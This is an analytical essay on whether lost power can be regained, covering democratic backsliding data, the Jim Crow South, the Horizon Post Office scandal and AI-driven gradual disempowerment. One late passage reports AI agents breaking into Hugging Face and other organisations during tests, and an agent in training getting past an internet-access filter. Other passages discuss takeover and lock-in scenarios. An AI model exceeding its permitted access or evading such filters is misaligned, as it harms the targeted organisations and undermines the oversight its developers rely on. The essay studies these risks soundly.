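
Nord and colleagues' 70% for recent decades excludes 40 declines that were still under way at the end of 2022, because nobody knows how they will end. If none of the 40 were reversed, the overall share would fall from 48% to 40%, and the recent share from 70% to 37% (32 of 86), below the share for the earlier period.

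Counting every unfinished decline as a failure understates how often declines are reversed, but leaving them all out overstates it. A country that recovers quickly enters the count as soon as its index rises by 0.03 in a year, while one that settles into stable dictatorship enters only after five years without movement. Recent successes therefore appear in the data sooner than recent failures, and the study does not establish that reversals have become more common.

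The definition of recovery is also generous. A country that fell by 0.24, the average decline, would count as restored after regaining only 0.15. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) reports that in 36 of the 68 restored cases, the country was not a democracy before the decline or after the recovery. People there regained the limited freedoms they had started with.

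Some reversals are also weak evidence about whether people can recover power by their own efforts. Denmark counts as a U-turn for 1940–46, but its recovery depended on the Allies defeating Germany. Argentina accounts for five of the 98 cases because soldiers repeatedly seized power and handed it back between 1930 and 1974, before seizing it again in 1976.

The rules also leave out real recoveries. Argentina's return to democracy in 1983 does not count, because six years separated the end of the decline from the start of the recovery. Nord and colleagues treat Pinochet's Chile as a durable dictatorship, although Chileans voted against keeping him in power in 1988 and he left the presidency in 1990. The declines not counted as U-turns therefore include some that were later reversed, so their share is not the share of losses that were permanent.

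Nord and Lindberg's V-Dem policy brief from January 2025 covers only declines that began in democracies. It reports that 46% of those since 1900 ended in recovery after a breakdown, as did 42% of those in the last 30 years. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down regained its earlier level of democracy if the decline had lasted more than ten years. They call reversal after that point "close to impossible".

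The most worrying V-Dem finding about slow losses of power is an apparent ten-year limit on how long a democracy can decline and still recover. Chile's decline was short because Pinochet took power in a coup. When elected leaders weaken a democracy gradually over a decade, they have time to replace the judges, officials and editors who might have stopped them. But few democracies have declined for that long, so the limit is a pattern in a small sample rather than a law.

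### Recoveries that did not last

Bianchi and colleagues also checked whether the U-turns that brought a country back to democracy lasted, meaning that the index stayed within 0.05 of its new level for five years. Of 21 such recoveries since 1994, five ended in 2022, too recently to judge. Only two of the other 16 met this test, Mali and Malawi, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. About four in five of the recoveries before 1994 had lasted.

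The article's percentages do not follow from its counts, so the exact shares are unreliable. Its test is also strict, because a fall of 0.05 is only half of what V-Dem requires to record a decline. A country could fail the test and still be much freer than it was under its autocrat. But two out of 16 is so low that a somewhat looser test would probably not support the optimistic reading either.

Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, count 25 countries since 1990 where elected governments gradually weakened democracy. Only four have recovered their original quality of democracy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which published the paper.

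| Count | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues, finished declines, 1900–2022 | 98 of 204 | 48% |
| The same, if every unfinished decline fails | 98 of 244 | 40% |
| Nord and colleagues, finished declines since the mid-1990s | 32 of 46 | 70% |
| The same, if every unfinished decline fails | 32 of 86 | 37% |
| Somer and McCoy, gradual declines since 1990, full recovery | 4 of 25 | 16% |
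| Bianchi and colleagues, recoveries since 1994 that lasted five years | 2 of 16 | 13% |

The last row's denominator differs from the others because it includes only countries that had already recovered. For slow losses of power, Somer and McCoy's count is the most relevant because it leaves out coups and foreign invasions. Nord and colleagues explain why those are easier to reverse. If soldiers suspend a parliament and leave soon afterwards, its members and officials can go back to work, but a government that has spent years filling institutions with its supporters leaves much less to restore. The 16% could still rise, since some of the other 21 countries may yet recover.

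*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which has the newest figures, lists 44 countries that were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. Ten of the 18 were reversing an earlier decline. Russia and Türkiye are no longer counted as declining, because their leaders have finished establishing stable autocracies. The number of declining countries can therefore fall even as autocracy becomes more entrenched.

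The ten U-turns have had very different results. Guatemala is slightly above its 2017 level, and Mauritius is a democracy again after a brief spell as an autocracy. Poland is still below where it was in 2015. Benin and Thailand have improved but remain autocracies. Zambia's voters removed an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021, but the country became an autocracy again in 2025 under the successor they elected. It still meets the technical definition of a U-turn. Moldova was one of the restored countries in the 2024 study and is now among the 44 in decline.

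V-Dem recalculates its figures for all past years with each release, so a country can also change category because experts have revised their ratings.

### Black voters in the American South

The removal of Black Americans' voting rights in the southern states lasted far too long to count as a U-turn under V-Dem's rules. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race, and Black men in the South voted and held office in large numbers. White Democrats drove many of them from the polls with violence and fraud. Then, starting with Mississippi's new constitution in 1890, southern states adopted poll taxes, literacy tests and registration rules that local officials could apply as they liked. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

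The loss was entrenched because the usual remedies depended on the vote. State legislators no longer needed Black support, so they had no reason to repeal the rules. Juries often came from lists of registered voters. When Jackson Giles, a Black man from Alabama, sued to be registered, the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1903. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that relief from a political wrong had to come from the people of the state or the political branches of the federal government. In Congress, southern members from one-party states rarely lost their seats, so they rose to run the committees and blocked civil rights bills for decades.

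The Voting Rights Act of 1965 came 75 years after the Mississippi constitution. Much of the pressure for it came from places that southern governments did not control. Millions of Black southerners moved to northern and western cities, where they could vote and politicians competed for their support. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, won a Supreme Court ruling in 1944 against the all-white Democratic primaries that decided most southern elections. Protesters in the South did the most dangerous work. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the buses for more than a year from December 1955. In March 1965 television viewers saw state troopers beat peaceful marchers at Selma, and Congress passed the act five months later.

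The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests, allowed federal officials to register voters, and required the states and counties with the worst records to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. In Mississippi, registration among eligible Black adults rose from about 7% to 60% in two years. Such a quick change suggests that the rules and fear of local officials, rather than indifference, had kept people from voting.

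A man who was 21 when Mississippi adopted its 1890 constitution would have been 96 in 1965, so nearly everyone who lost the vote in the 1890s died without getting it back. Their children and grandchildren attended schools that white legislators underfunded. After George White of North Carolina left the House of Representatives in 1901, no southern state elected another Black member until 1972. Society recovered mainly through people who had not borne the full loss, as it did with lead.

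Later governments can also weaken what earlier ones restored. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which states needed federal approval to change their voting rules. In the 2026 report, Nord and colleagues find that the overall level of American democracy has fallen back to where it was in 1965. They attribute the decline to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency and consider the situation fundamentally different from the civil rights era. They also find that elections have remained stable for now.

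### Elites who outlast a change in the rules

Restoring the vote may not restore the power that should come with it. In their 2008 paper *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish power that the law gives people, such as the vote, from power that comes from money, organisation or the threat of force. A reform that gives ordinary citizens more legal power also gives the elite a reason to spend more on the other kind, for example on lobbying, bribery or intimidation. Because the elite is small, each member gains enough from this spending to have good reason to contribute. In their model, the extra spending can partly or completely cancel out the reform, so that economic policy still favours the elite even though elections continue.

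The American South after the Civil War fits the model well. The law gave Black men the vote, and landowners and their allies responded with violence, then with new laws. But a model can show only that this is possible and under what conditions, not how often it happens.

From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish colonial government made villages in part of the Andes send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), economist Melissa Dell compared districts just inside the boundary of this area with otherwise similar districts just outside. Roughly two centuries after the forced labour ended, household consumption was about 25% lower inside the boundary, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher.

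Melissa Dell attributes the lasting economic harm of Peru's mining mita, a colonial forced labour system, to missing investment rather than a surviving elite. The colonial government had kept large landowners out of the mita area because they competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, landowners with secure property had the influence to get roads built, and those districts are still better connected to markets. The mita area did not get comparable roads after the forced labour ended. Ending an abuse of power can therefore leave most of the economic loss in place even if the people responsible have gone.

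Bianchi and colleagues describe a faster version of the problem in present-day Poland. After winning power in 2015, the Law and Justice party gained control of public broadcasting and filled the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews laws, with its allies. It lost the 2023 election. The tribunal then obstructed the new government's reform of the media, and the president, an ally of the old government, vetoed bills to reform the tribunal. Another candidate backed by Law and Justice won the presidency in 2025. The new government could respect the rules and wait, or break them to remove the old appointees quickly, which would make it easier for the next government to do the same.

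New leaders may also want to keep the powers their predecessors gathered. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 after promising to limit its powers. Three years later he dismissed his prime minister and gave the job to the former president he had defeated. He had to reinstate the prime minister, but the former president's brother won the next presidential election.

### What people used to regain power

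In six of the ten U-turns under way in 2025, the turning point was an election that the ruling side lost: Zambia in 2021, Brazil in 2022, Guatemala and Poland in 2023, and Botswana and Mauritius in 2024. Governments that had tilted these elections in their own favor still had to hold them and leave office when they lost.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared Brazil, Poland, Zambia and Senegal. It found that in all four, civil society groups survived and could tell citizens about the damage to their democracy, and opposition parties formed coalitions that reached beyond their usual supporters. Courts and foreign pressure mattered to varying degrees. Senegal has since joined V-Dem's list of countries where democracy is declining, so removing a leader this way may not be enough to protect democracy afterward.

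Nord and Lindberg's brief gives a similar list. Independent courts can block a leader's attempts to weaken the checks on his power, as they did in South Korea. Fair elections played a part in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023. Mass protests have often helped, but they can also bring more repression. Foreign support helps only where strong domestic groups already exist. Legislatures can do very little once a decline has started. Attempts to remove a leader by irregular means most often end in democratic breakdown, although Bolivia regained democratic status about a year after the army forced President Evo Morales to resign in 2019.

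These lists come from comparing countries that recovered, and strong courts or an active civil society may exist because a country was more democratic to begin with. That makes it hard to say how much any one factor would help elsewhere. But leaders who are dismantling democracy seem to consider these factors important, judging by what they attack. The table shows how many of the 44 declining countries in the 2026 report had got substantially worse on each measure.

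| What got worse | Countries, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Government censorship of the media | 32 |
| Repression of civil society groups | 30 |
| Independence of the body that runs elections | 25 |
| Freedom and fairness of elections | 20 |
| Legislature's oversight of the government | 19 |

In older cases, rulers depended on others for taxes or obedience. In 1640 Charles I of England, who had governed for eleven years without Parliament, recalled it because he needed taxes to pay for a war with the Scots. In March 1920 right-wing officers seized Berlin, but workers went on a general strike, civil servants refused to carry out orders, and the coup collapsed within days. In the Philippines in 1986, soldiers sent to crush a mutiny against Ferdinand Marcos would not fire on the crowds in their way, and he fled the country. Nord and colleagues also list Marcos among the rulers who built a durable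 autocracy.

All three rulers depended on people who could refuse them. AI might reduce that dependence if machines can do the work, raise the revenue and enforce the orders.

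## Whether influence lost to AI systems could be regained

Charles I, the Berlin officers and Marcos all failed because they needed other people. In their work on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they cannot run without them, and that this dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. AI could remove the dependence even if no AI system sought power or suddenly became much more capable.

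### The argument in six steps

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these institutions in line partly by deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because the institutions need their labour and thought.
3. If AI reduces that need, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
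5. The institutions affect one another, so one that stops serving people can drag the others with it.
6. If enough of them go wrong together, people will be unable to command resources or change outcomes, and may struggle even to survive.

Wage earners are also customers. Household spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to labour, a share that has barely changed in over a century. Firms therefore have to make things that workers want to buy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and firms would have less reason to cater to ordinary customers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may leave few tasks to move to.

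Competition is expected to drive the shift of influence to AI systems, because a firm that insists on close human oversight would lose business to one that does not. Skills may also decline before AI takes over the work, since few people will train for years for a job that AI might take. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes an early form of this in software. AI-written code still needs experienced people to check and maintain it, but companies that cut junior posts save money now and lose the jobs in which people gain that experience.

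People could live well on dividends or government payments while having less and less say over what the economy is for, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford necessities even as the economy booms.

In culture, ideas have always needed people to pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems wrote, spread and selected most ideas, a harmful one could flourish without human believers. New ideas would also arrive faster. It took people time to learn to distrust spam, and they would have less time to learn which new ideas to distrust.

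Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave governments a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights. AI that produced most of the tax revenue and ran the security forces would remove that reason. It would also replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

The nearest thing to an observed case of the mechanism is the "rentier state", a government that lives on oil money or similar income and depends less on its citizens, who therefore have less hold over it. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is, so good institutions can outlast one of the needs that support them. Norway also still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers. Nobody has seen what happens when a government needs them for none of these things.

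### When the harm weakens the response

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Governments can regulate companies and voters can discipline governments, but the tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes.

Even a well-meant remedy for job losses can reduce people's influence over their government. If AI took most jobs and the government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, people would no longer be poor, but they would depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. If they objected to something it did, they could no longer threaten to withhold taxes, one of their oldest forms of leverage, and the government could threaten to cut off their income.

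The comparison with lead and smoking fails here because those harms left Congress and the courts able to act, however late. People who lose influence to AI systems lose the means of correcting that loss, so delay can both increase the toll and reduce the chance that the loss is ever corrected.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose influence and never again have a realistic means of restoring it, so a reduced chance of recovery is not enough. Delegation alone does not meet this test either, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues show how people could permanently lose the means of restoring their influence, but not that they would. They think people can still intervene now.

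"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking how much influence people have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and making democratic processes faster and more representative. It predicts that limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps, because the more profit a limit prevents, the stronger the temptation to get around it, and a country that accepts the limit may fall behind one that does not.

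Nobody has a sound estimate of how likely the whole sequence is. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He puts most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is a judgment and is not derived from data.

### Other ways a loss could become permanent

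Gradual disempowerment is only one route to lasting change. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an August 2025 paper, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, argues that several events fairly likely to happen within our lifetimes would have extremely persistent effects. Among these events, his summary for Forethought, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists a global concentration of power, institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), and the first people who never die of old age. He is not very confident that they will happen.

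A small group that seized power with AI's help would not need the cooperation that coups have usually depended on. Its AI systems could do the work of any civil servants who refused to obey.

Institutions enforced by AGI could outlast those run by people. Laws change partly because the people who apply them retire, die or change their minds. AI systems given a fixed set of goals could be copied exactly and checked against the original, so the rules might mean the same thing in a thousand years. Even a constitution that most people supported could lock in a mistake this way, as a slave-owning society's might have locked in slavery.

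| Route | Does anyone intend it? | Would people see it happen? | Who decides afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily | Perhaps not | AI systems, or nobody in particular |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Yes | Yes, at least by the end | The group |
| Goals fixed in AI-enforced institutions | Yes, perhaps with wide support | Yes, when the rules are adopted | The founders, even after their deaths |

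These routes can also lead to one another. A public that had already lost most of its economic and political influence would find it harder to resist a seizure of power.

A loss does not have to be permanent at the start. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment becomes a longer one. Suppose a world government has a 10% chance of losing power in each decade. If that risk never changes, its chance of lasting 500 years is about 0.5%. If the government uses each decade to halve the risk in the next, its chance of never losing power is

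$$(1-0.1)(1-0.05)(1-0.025)\cdots \approx 0.81$$

If a government's risk of falling halved every decade, it would have a 29% chance of lasting forever, even if that risk was 50% in its first decade. Past dictatorships could not keep halving their risk, because dictators age, successors quarrel and soldiers change sides. MacAskill's argument depends on technology removing those weaknesses.

### The case for expecting resistance

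Jedlička's critique, published in August 2026, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. It draws on both the example of the Luddites and reactance theory, a finding from social psychology that people who feel a freedom slipping away become motivated to win it back. The theory predicts that resistance to AI will grow as the losses mount. Jedlička expects this resistance to be better organised than the Luddites' was, because many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals. Some people would side with AI, especially those whose jobs depend on it, so he imagines political conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", whereas Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe a slow drift.

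Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform, since the European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of AI companies. These differences could make lost influence easier to regain, because people in one country can sometimes help those in another, much as Black voters in northern cities helped Black people in the South. China is a poor example, though, because Party control may keep power from AI companies without giving it to the public.

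His most original point is that forecasts change behaviour. People may react to the prospect of powerful AI strongly enough to redirect it before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". A prediction of disempowerment could therefore help prevent it. The idea of gradual disempowerment seems to be spreading. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explains it to a general audience using an imaginary hammer factory, whose owner replaces first the workers and then the managers, though the title suggests that most readers had not heard of the idea.

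Kulveit and colleagues do briefly discuss revolt, and think an AI-equipped security force might predict and prevent unrest before it became dangerous. Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, delay change for decades or even settle a society's path for good. He also warns against survivorship bias, or judging the odds only from those who survived. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but he sees no assurance that they would escape one set by AI smarter than they are, and he accepts that control could be lost permanently.

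### Motive against means

A toy model shows where the two sides disagree. Let $I$ be people's influence over their institutions, from 0 to 1, and suppose AI wears it down by $d$ a year. People win some back by resisting, which takes both motive and means. Motive grows with the amount they have lost, $1-I$. Means shrink as influence shrinks, so they are proportional to $I$. With a constant $k$ for how effective resistance is, the change each year is

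$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I\,(1-I) - d$$

Jedlička stresses the motive, and Kulveit and colleagues stress the means. The table gives the results for $k = 0.2$. All the numbers are invented because nobody has measured these quantities.

| Yearly pressure from AI ($d$) | Influence settles at | Lost for good if it falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.03 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.045 | 66% | 34% |
| Above 0.05 | No stable level | Always lost unless the pressure falls |

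Under mild pressure, people lose some influence and then hold on to the rest, much as Jedlička expects. Below the threshold in the last column, they have every reason to resist but too little influence left to do so. As the pressure rises, the level at which people hold on and the threshold move closer together. Above a pressure of 0.05, resistance fails no matter how much influence people start with.

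If the pressure rises suddenly from 0.03 to 0.06, influence falls from 82% to nothing in about 47 years. The decline starts at 3 percentage points a year, slows to 1 point a year near the halfway mark, and then speeds up again. People living through the slowdown could easily think that resistance was working.

For the first 43 of those years, lowering the pressure back to 0.03 would let influence recover. So even in a model where the loss becomes irreversible, a slow decline leaves a long time to act, provided someone still has the power to reduce the pressure.

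### Slow adoption and old inequalities

Narayanan and Kapoor would question whether the pressure ever gets that high. They expect AI to spread slowly, institutions to adapt as it does, and a growing share of human work to be supervising AI. If they are right, people would remain necessary even when AI did most of the tasks.

This is the strongest objection to step 3, because the rest of the argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that supervision costs money, so a competitor can save by doing less of it. Whether firms keep supervisors probably depends on how often the supervisors catch expensive mistakes. If they do so regularly, firms have a financial reason to keep them. If AI becomes reliable enough that they rarely do, only law or custom would keep them in place.

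Other sceptics argue that ordinary people have little of this influence to lose. A majority of citizens cannot directly order a company to switch off a data centre. Rich people and large companies shaped laws long before AI, and some companies break those laws. On this view, AI continues an old concentration of power, and the old remedies, such as competition law and limits on political spending, still apply.

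A large majority that cares enough about something can usually get a law passed, as eventually happened with restrictions on lead and cigarettes. Earlier concentrations of power also left the powerful in need of workers, customers and soldiers. Sceptics are right that the concentration of power is an old trend. The dispute is over what happens if it continues until the powerful no longer need those people.

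Early evidence might not show whether influence lost to AI systems could be regained. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. In that first period, people who use AI well would gain influence at the expense of those who do not, which is ordinary inequality.

Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people who lost their wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Most people would start with far less capital than those aristocrats had.

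### The Horizon convictions

The British Post Office trusted a computer system too much and took a very long time to stop. From 1999 its branches used Horizon, an accounting system from the Japanese company Fujitsu. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible when Horizon showed money missing. The software was faulty, but the Post Office treated the shortfalls as theft or fraud and prosecuted many subpostmasters itself.

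Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chaired the public inquiry and published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. The figures below come from two accounts of that volume, Payne's (2025) *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* and City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

| Harm | People |
|---|---|
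| Wrongly convicted, 1999–2015 | about 1,000 |
| Imprisoned | 236 |
| Eligible to claim compensation | about 10,000 |
| Told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide | at least 59 |
| Attempted suicide | 10 |
| May have killed themselves because of the scandal | 13 |

The suicide figures are probably incomplete, because they rely on people who came forward or families who did.

Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. Convictions continued for six years after this warning. If the 1,000 convictions had been spread evenly from 1999 to 2015, about 350 would have come after the warning, but City AM reports that most of the cases date from the 2000s, so the true number is probably lower. Most of the convictions therefore came before the public had heard anything was wrong.

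Williams found that a number of Post Office employees knew, or should have known, much earlier that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors. If the delay is counted from then, it caused many more of the convictions.

Faults in the Post Office's Horizon software were hard to expose. Subpostmasters were the people most likely to notice a false shortfall, but reporting one made them suspects. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records that could supply that evidence. Accused subpostmasters therefore had almost no way to prove that the software was at fault.

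The Post Office defended the system for years after that. In 2015 it sacked Second Sight, the independent investigators it had brought in, and ended a mediation scheme. It spent more than £100 million of public money fighting subpostmasters in court. More than 500 of them sued in 2017 and won a settlement of £58 million, most of which went on legal costs. Martin Griffiths, a subpostmaster, killed himself in 2013. The inquiry heard that the Post Office had his widow sign a non-disclosure agreement in return for compensation paid in instalments, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*.

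The High Court ruled in 2019 that Horizon had contained serious errors. But Parliament did not quash the remaining convictions in bulk until 2024, after more than 10 million people had watched a television drama about the case. That was 15 years after Computer Weekly's article and about 25 years after the first convictions.

Correction did not end the losses here either. By June 2025 subpostmasters had received more than £1 billion in compensation, but Hyde (2026) argues in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that the claims process is still slow and adversarial. The Department for Work and Pensions had also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that reviews of those cases were still dragging on in July 2026. The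 Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* explains that the first volume of the inquiry's report left the question of blame to a later volume.

The case supports part of the argument about disempowerment. It happened without intelligent software or a plan to take power, and each prosecution could look reasonable to someone who believed the accounts. The people harmed lost their credibility along with their money, so they had less chance of being heard.

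People outside the Post Office did not depend on its Horizon software. Journalists could investigate, a judge could examine the evidence, and Parliament could change the law. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which AI systems also do much of the journalism, judging and lawmaking. Horizon also had bugs, and proof of a bug can settle an argument, but there may be no bug to find if people lose influence to AI systems that work well.

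People were responsible in this case, because managers and lawyers chose to defend the false figures that Horizon produced. An organisation with better managers might have corrected the problem within a year or two, so Horizon is a weak guide to how long a typical correction would take.

### Delegation inside an AI company

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published one of the few measures of how fast people hand over skilled work to AI. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

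This is Anthropic's report on its own product, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised the work. Leading a task is different from deciding which tasks to do, so the figure could rise a lot while managers still made every important decision.

Anthropic's work has sped up less than the share of its code written by Claude might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. Anthropic is also not typical. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's programming tool, Claude Code, produced about 4.5% of public code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. Other companies' tools add to that share, but the gap between 80% at Anthropic and 4.5% on GitHub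 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a capability spreads much more slowly than it develops.

The measure also doesn't track public influence. Anthropic's staff chose to delegate the work and could take it back. Citizens' influence over government might fall sharply even if every company in the country used less AI than Anthropic, or hold steady even if they all used more.

Claude went from leading almost none of the work to leading a quarter of it in six months, which is evidence of how quickly delegation can happen once a system is good enough. By comparison, air bags took seven years to go from the first cars fitted with them to half of new cars.

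Perhaps the most relevant detail is that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. A bottleneck can mean that people are still doing something the machines cannot, but it is also the first thing a company in a race will try to remove. Anthropic describes three possible futures, in which progress stalls, people keep overall direction while small firms do the work of enormous ones, or AI systems improve themselves with little human help. It places itself on the second path.

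### Whether a slow loss would make anyone stop

AI companies stopped some work in 2026 after things went visibly wrong. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, then halted some tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

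The response to the Hugging Face attack took weeks, whereas the response to cigarettes took decades. The attack had a date, a victim that knew it had been attacked, and a company whose systems were responsible. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of influence that could happen without any of these.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that leading AI companies typically test for hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a sudden loss of control. He treats gradual loss of control as a separate danger. An AI system could pass all three tests and still replace the people whose participation keeps a government responsive.

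*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments have the same weakness. They attend to visible problems with small consequences and neglect less visible ones with large consequences. Each time officials let AI bypass human judgment, they get less practice at exercising judgment, until people can still vote but no longer have the power that voting gave them. The argument is theoretical and without data, but the asbestos case fits the claim about neglecting less visible problems well.

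Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, worked with the mathematician Alvin Moon to model how people might lose control of decisions. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he describes three ways this could happen. Automation may remove people from a decision, AI systems may effectively join the group that makes it, or AI may choose which options people see. He considers the last the most subtle because people don't miss options they never knew about. He says they might not even feel a loss, since decisions would seem to be getting easier.

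A single event can still draw attention to a slow harm. The Post Office's Horizon software had been ruining people for more than two decades when a television drama about it appeared, and Parliament acted within months. Something similar could happen with AI, perhaps when a government ignores a large protest because it no longer needs the protesters, but by then they might no longer be able to make it listen.

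Boudreaux suggests watching trends instead of waiting for an event. He would measure how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. The override rate is the easiest to misread, because a low rate can mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that people have stopped checking. Post Office prosecutors seldom overrode Horizon, but that didn't show whether Horizon was accurate.

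An office can test whether its human oversight of an AI system is more than a formality by inserting deliberate errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures. An office that failed would find out while it could still retrain or replace the reviewers.
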